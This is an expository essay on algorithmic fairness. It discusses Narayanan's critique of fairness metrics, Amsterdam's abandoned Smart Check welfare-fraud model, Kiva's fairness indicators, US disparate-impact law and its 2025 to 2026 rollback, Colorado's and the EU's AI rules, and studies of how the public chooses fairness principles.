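- Portability trap: reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for, where it may mislead or do harm.
- Formalism trap: assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, including their ability to contest a decision.
- Ripple effect trap: overlooking how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it.
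- Solutionism trap: failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

Narayanan uses the framing trap to explain why computer scientists like fairness metrics, which give them a clean technical problem by setting the organization aside. Companies had their own reason to welcome the metrics, since adjusting a model threatens them less than systemic reform does.

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead, which include the officials who set the goals, the software, and the staff who apply the policies to individuals. This raises questions that a fairness metric doesn't address. A welfare agency could ask whether the money it spends predicting who is neediest would do more good if it were used to help more people. A college that offers counseling to students at risk of dropping out could ask whom the counseling would help. A student who is failing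 and a student who plans to leave for a startup may have the same risk score, but counseling would help the failing student far more.

An organization also needs a way to correct its mistakes. Narayanan thinks many of the worst harms come from a lack of explanations and appeals, which developers resist providing because they require paying people. Vendors often promise full automation and then, when errors occur, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

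### Why measure the algorithm at all?

The phrase "category error" is stronger than the argument supports. People call food healthy because it helps make those who eat it healthy, and nobody considers that a category error. An algorithm could be fair in a similar derived sense if its statistics reliably affected how an institution treated people. Sometimes they do, as in the American health program where doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the risk scores.

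Narayanan accepts metrics as diagnostics, which is close to Fleisher's view that they provide evidence, but he says institutions should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He also lists disparities that organizations dealt with after outside pressure. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped its résumé screener, and British police revised a risk tool that had raised concerns about how it treated people from poorer neighborhoods.

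He considers such successes rare, but a list of public controversies will undercount them, because a disparity that a company fixes before launch may never cause a controversy.

His own examples also depend on measuring the parts of an institution. Stevenson had to separate the effect of the tool from that of the judges to explain the gap in Kentucky. The claim that no tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain is about the tools' predictions, and so is the complaint that hiring software doesn't work. These cases are good reasons to measure more of the institution as well as the algorithm.

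### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A welfare project in Amsterdam tested both views. The city measured its algorithm with unusual care, while representatives of the people the algorithm would affect objected to the whole plan. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published by MIT Technology Review and republished by the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

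Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, a scandal broke over the national government's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. National officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

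Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

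It also wanted wrongful investigations to be equally common in every group. It measured this with the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by the number who didn't need investigating. The table compares several metrics for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
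|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of people flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favors non-Dutch applicants. The city decided against that metric because it thought the metric focused too much on efficiency and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

The city's choice of metric also had a limitation. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating. A model that wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group would satisfy the metric, but it would flag 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't.

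The city first tried the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which Guo and Geiger say organizations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

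To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used to train it. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigation. This weakened the association between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap in the false positive share almost vanished. But the gap in the last row's metric grew. The model had also been wrongly flagging parents more often than everyone else, a bias the city hadn't checked for, and that gap grew too.

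In 2023 it ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time, Lighthouse Reports found, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The threshold was probably too low, because over half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but the low threshold doesn't easily explain why the bias reversed.

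The city's own documents are more favorable. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim that predates the pilot's results. An account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the pilot reduced false positives and that its bias analysis was inconclusive. The reported reduction in false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, and the account gives no figures to support it.

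The second is more plausible, because the pilot was small. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

### The recipients' objections

The city had consulted its Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefits recipients and advocates. In March 2022, before the model's first test, the Council called for the project to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also thought that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Equalizing error rates couldn't have resolved the complaint about proportionality, because that complaint applies to everyone the system screens.

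Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

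Much of this supports Narayanan. Good results on old applications didn't predict the results on live ones, and the recipients' main objections weren't about gaps between groups. But the Council's letter hadn't stopped the project, whereas the tests for bias gave the city a reason to stop it. Without those tests, the city might also never have learned about the bias in its caseworkers' decisions.

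It then went back to relying on those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Guo and Geiger that stopping was itself "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. If fairness is a property of the institution, abandoning the algorithm didn't make Amsterdam's welfare office fair.

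### Measuring more than outcomes

An organization can also try to monitor complaints that have nothing to do with error rates. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) explores this with Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, which affects who gets funded. In three workshops, nine Kiva employees discussed what would make the site's search results and recommendation emails fair.

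Many of their concerns went beyond who gets a loan. One employee thought that lenders would favor a borrower whose photo showed a large, clear, smiling face. Another asked "how much do we want to play God" in deciding which loans have the most impact. A third suggested giving each loan a turn in a prominent place, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Some worried that recommendations based on a lender's past choices would keep the lender from discovering other kinds of loans. But familiar loans might keep lenders coming back, which would help borrowers.

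Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues organized these concerns using organizational justice, a theory that researchers first developed to study how employers treat employees.

| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Examples of proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Whether outcomes are fair | Funding rates for different groups of borrowers; risk to lenders compared with impact on borrowers |
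| Procedural | Whether the way of reaching decisions is fair | Share of users who search for loans and share who rely on recommendations; users' opinions of the algorithmic tools |
| Interactional | Whether people are treated and represented with respect | Emotion conveyed in photos; depth and quality of the information given to lenders |

The plan is to put such indicators on a dashboard so that employees with different priorities can discuss the same evidence. Kiva has not yet deployed the dashboard.

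The indicators have no built-in standard of fairness. If 70 percent of lenders relied on recommendations, Kiva might be steering them too much or giving them what they want. Some indicators are also closer to ordinary fairness metrics than their labels suggest. For example, checking whether borrowers with smiling photos get funded more often compares outcomes, even though the photos come under interactional justice. But a dashboard that includes these indicators could at least prompt someone to ask how Kiva portrays its borrowers.

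No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers across 79 countries would have been difficult. Employees who work closely with borrowers can pass on some of their concerns, but they may be less likely to question whether Kiva should use a system at all, the kind of question the Participation Council raised in Amsterdam.

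## Who decides which standard of fairness applies?

Amsterdam's officials picked their own fairness metric, and Kiva's employees proposed their own indicators. Discrimination law limits institutions' choices by forbidding some ways of treating people. The law rarely names a metric, so a judge, a regulator or a standards committee usually has to turn its general wording into a test.

### Treatment and impact

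American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention the trait but disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither had much to do with doing the job well, and both excluded black workers more often. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the law also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts this history in *Constitutionality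 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that attacks the doctrine.

In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
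3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The ban on disparate treatment fits the narrow view of equal opportunity, on which an employer should treat similarly qualified people alike. Disparate impact is harder to classify. It doesn't demand statistical parity, because an employer can keep a hiring standard that produces a large gap between groups if the job requires that standard. One can read the doctrine as a way to catch employers who hide an intent to discriminate, with the gap as evidence, or as a ban on needless barriers, whatever the employer intended. The second reading is close to Hellman's duty not to compound injustice. Duke Power's black workers had gone to inferior segregated schools, and the company's requirements put them at a further disadvantage because of it.

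### The four-fifths rule

The first step requires deciding how large a gap matters. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a call center uses a model to screen 200 white and 100 black applicants, and it passes 100 of the white applicants (50 percent) and 35 of the black applicants (35 percent). The black applicants' rate is 70 percent of the white applicants' rate, which is below the threshold. The model would have had to pass 40 black applicants to reach 80 percent.

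The rule compares acceptance rates, which can hide a large gap in rejection rates. If the model passed 95 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of black applicants, the ratio of the two rates would be 84 percent. The call center would satisfy the rule while rejecting black applicants at four times the rate of white applicants.

The rule resembles statistical parity with a margin, but a company that fails it can still defend its model. Suppose the model counts a long commute against applicants, and black applicants tend to live farther away. The company could present evidence that people with short commutes stay longer. The applicants might reply that a model without the commute would pass 42 of the 100 black applicants and as many white applicants as before. But if the share of new employees who stay for a year would fall from 80 to 79 percent, someone has to decide whether passing seven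 more black applicants justifies that drop.

The Guidelines also explain how an employer can show that a selection procedure is valid, for instance by demonstrating construct validity. But they don't require a validity study if the procedure has no adverse impact. This helps explain Narayanan's complaint that vendors of hiring software advertise bias audits and avoid tests of whether their products work. Software that scored people at random would show no adverse impact in a large enough sample, so the Guidelines wouldn't require its users to validate it.

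### The federal government against disparate impact

In the April 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws. He argued that the doctrine all but forces employers to consider race.

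The Office of Legal Counsel developed that argument in its opinion of June 9, 2026, which the EEOC had requested. A main example is the 2009 case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose such a suit.

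According to the Office of Legal Counsel, disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to find practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational business purpose, and a worker would have to propose an alternative that works equally well, taking costs into account. The call center could then keep counting the commute, because dropping it would lower retention by a point. Even under this reading, an employer might lose if its software scored applicants higher for having a bookshelf in the background, which has no plausible connection to most jobs.

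The conflict in *Ricci* is real. If the call center raised every black applicant's score to close the gap, it would be treating people differently because of race. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that stopped counting the commute in order to help black applicants might therefore be breaking the law. But if the new model worked equally well, refusing to adopt it could also make the company liable. This leaves it unclear what a cautious employer should do after finding such a gap.

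The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Court accepted that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent, but ruled against it because Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The Office of Legal Counsel points to signs that the company did intend to discriminate, such as introducing a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Duke Power may have had that intent, but the Court did not rule against it for that reason.

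*The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Workers can still bring their own claims, including under state laws, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It also plans to rescind interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. A rejected applicant can still sue over disparate impact but is unlikely to get much help from the federal government.

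### Colorado replaces a duty with a set of rights

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. It never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which concerns automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement to conduct impact assessments, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

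The remaining provisions mostly give individuals rights. Companies have to tell people about the technology, and someone who gets an unfavorable decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects that individuals can't sue under the law and that many industries are exempt.

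In the terms of the COMPAS dispute, Colorado has moved from comparative fairness toward non-comparative fairness. A rejected applicant can use the new rights without knowing how anyone else fared. These rights resemble the explanations and appeals that Narayanan thinks institutions too often lack, but they don't help anyone discover a pattern across applicants. If a model rejected twice as many women as men, each woman might check her own data and find it correct. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to notice the gap before they could challenge it.

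Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* in late November that the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its details are still in dispute. The attorney general's office published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, while EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

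### Buying neutral language models

In July 2025, Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14319, about the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into them unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order doesn't regulate models that companies sell to anyone else.

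One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. That is a factual mistake that a descriptive test would catch. Neutrality is harder to define for a picture of "an engineer", since people disagree about the right mix of races and sexes. A developer who makes no adjustment still passes on whatever mix the model learned. Disclosure at least lets an agency see which choice the developer made.

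### Indirect discrimination by an algorithm

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a group, such as people of one sex, at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The definition doesn't require intent to discriminate and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

Two rulings about Facebook show how this works for an algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real jobs in the Netherlands, France and other countries. It asked Facebook to show each ad to adults in the country and let the algorithm choose which adults saw it. In France, women made up 93 percent of the people who saw an ad for a preschool teacher and 6 percent of those who saw one for a mechanic. If men and women use Facebook in equal numbers, a woman was about one fifteenth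 as likely as a man to see the mechanic ad.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job ads. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Both are official equality bodies, not courts, so their rulings don't bind Meta as a judgment would. The practice was neutral on its face because the employer hadn't asked for men or women, but it put people at a disadvantage because they can't apply for a job they never hear about. Meta could cite a legitimate aim, showing people ads that interest them, but it didn't persuade either body that the difference in who saw the ads was justified.

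The algorithm may have predicted correctly that more women than men would click on the ad for a teacher. In that case, its data accurately described a labor market divided by gender, and using that data helped preserve the division. The European test requires the company to justify this, but it doesn't settle what share of the audience should have been women. The target could be half, or the share of women among people looking for such work.

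Meta had already accepted a target in the United States when it settled a Justice Department case about housing ads in 2022. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with everyone the advertiser was willing to reach, and then narrows the difference. One weakness of this target is that the audience the advertiser chooses may itself be unrepresentative.

### Standards that nobody voted on

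The EU's AI Act doesn't settle which standard of fairness applies either. Article 10 requires that the data behind high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, be relevant and sufficiently representative. This addresses statistical bias, but records that accurately describe underpaid borrowers could still meet the requirement. Developers must also look for biases in the data that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and try to prevent them. That includes indirect discrimination, so it again matters whether a disparity is justified, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding this.

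These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Goodwin notes that in May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay.

The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer looked for fairness requirements in four EU laws that govern AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the AI Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but doesn't require it of anyone. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but lawmakers dropped it from the final text. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content for fairness to come from technical standards, or from duties under other names, such as transparency and non-discrimination.

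A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which was still a draft in October 2026. The people drafting it are mostly technical experts nominated by national standards bodies, and many work for the companies that will have to follow it. If they recommend a particular metric, they may in practice settle a question that the Parliament tried to address and then left out.

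### Should the public decide?

Narayanan argues that no expert can determine how much disparity is acceptable. In 2016 Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to decide which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. An investigation found that the chosen neighborhoods covered over twice as large a share of white residents as of black residents. Narayanan calls the policy unjust because it perpetuates the effects of segregation and unequal incomes. But he thinks the public should decide how much Amazon must do to make up for centuries of injustice, through democratic debate as well as elections. Scholars can try to change public opinion, but they shouldn't expect to dictate the answer.

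One of his reasons is that presenting fairness as a technical matter lets people bring in their values through a "back door". In organ transplants, he argues, algorithms came to give more weight to total benefit and less to other moral considerations, such as who deserves an organ, without much public awareness or debate. Someone has to tell the software what to maximize, so software developers often make such choices, although nobody gave them the authority.

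His other, practical reason is that a fairness standard the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophy behind it. The American government's campaign against disparate impact supports this prediction. But resistance doesn't show that a standard is wrong. Many white Southerners would have voted against *Griggs* in 1971, but the black workers at Duke Power would still have had a good complaint.

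This is the usual argument for rights that majorities can't override. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should protect minorities in particular, because they can lose repeatedly when others make the rules. People disadvantaged by an algorithm may be in an even weaker position, since many don't know that it treated their group differently.

Jeremy Waldron, a philosopher of law, replies that citizens disagree in good faith about what rights people have, and that judges do too. When judges disagree, they also settle the matter by majority vote, but with far fewer voters. American discrimination law supports some of this, because it shows that the protection a right gives can depend on how judges interpret it. In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion on workers even after the employer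 had given a business reason. Two years later Congress, the elected branch, moved that burden to the employer. In April 2026 the Court narrowed a voting rights law in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and the Office of Legal Counsel now uses that decision as a model for narrowing Title VII.

Courts are better at ruling out particular practices than at setting targets. A judge can find that Facebook's job ads disadvantage women without deciding on the ideal audience. A legislature or a company can then choose among the policies the ruling still allows.

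### Experts and the people affected

Voters and judges can't choose well unless someone explains the choices to them, including that an imperfect model can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ. Narayanan also draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that people can't rank their values in the abstract. He thought they learn how much they value safety compared with liberty by comparing actual policies. If so, asking the public to vote for a metric would be of little use. Experts could instead present several versions of a system and estimate how each would affect people.

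But experts can also exclude the people a debate concerns. In March 2026 Stanford Law School hosted a conference on AI and discrimination law for AI researchers, technology companies, civil rights lawyers and law professors. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), the organizers didn't allow recording or identify the participants, so that people could speak candidly. Closed meetings may produce better arguments, but they can't make a standard legitimate for people who had no say in it.

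People who live with a system often notice what its designers have missed. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the amount of data the city collected, a problem that comparing error rates would not have revealed. But taxpayers and applicants waiting for help also have a stake in a welfare system, so giving benefits recipients a veto would let one group decide for the rest. Requiring the city to answer recipients' objections in public before it builds anything would be easier to defend.

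### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to make people's choice of principles less self-interested is to hide from them how it will affect them. Rawls imagined people choosing this way, behind what he called a veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this idea with 2,508 people in five studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023).

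Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. Each chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help the group. The assistant could maximize the total harvest, mostly by helping in the dense fields, or it could give priority to the worst-off member. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others didn't. The harvest affected participants' pay.

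People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew their position. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by that choice in a later round, when they knew how it would affect them. Neither their political views nor their attitudes to risk adequately explained the difference.

People behind the veil don't have to make this choice. Someone with an equal chance of being in either group would expect 9.5 units from the city's policy X and 8.5 from policy Z. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind a veil would maximize the average, which here means choosing X. The participants who favored the worst off gave up some expected benefit to help whoever ended up last, much as a supporter of Z would.

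The experiment is better evidence about impartiality than about fairness between social groups. Chance determined who got a sparse field, nobody had a history of mistreatment, and participants had only two principles to choose from. They also knew exactly who was worst off, while banks and courts often don't know this.

Other studies have asked people about fairness more directly and found less support for protecting the worst off. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) gave people scenarios about predicting reoffending and skin cancer, and found that statistical parity matched their judgments better than more complicated criteria. When the stakes were high, participants cared more about accuracy than equality, which suggests that the public may not endorse one metric in every setting.

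A later project let people write the principles themselves. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The model Anthropic then trained on the results showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than a model trained on the company's own principles. But the method kept only statements that had support across groups with different opinions. A proposal that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights divided the participants, so the organizers left it out, along with a rival proposal that favored individual liberty.
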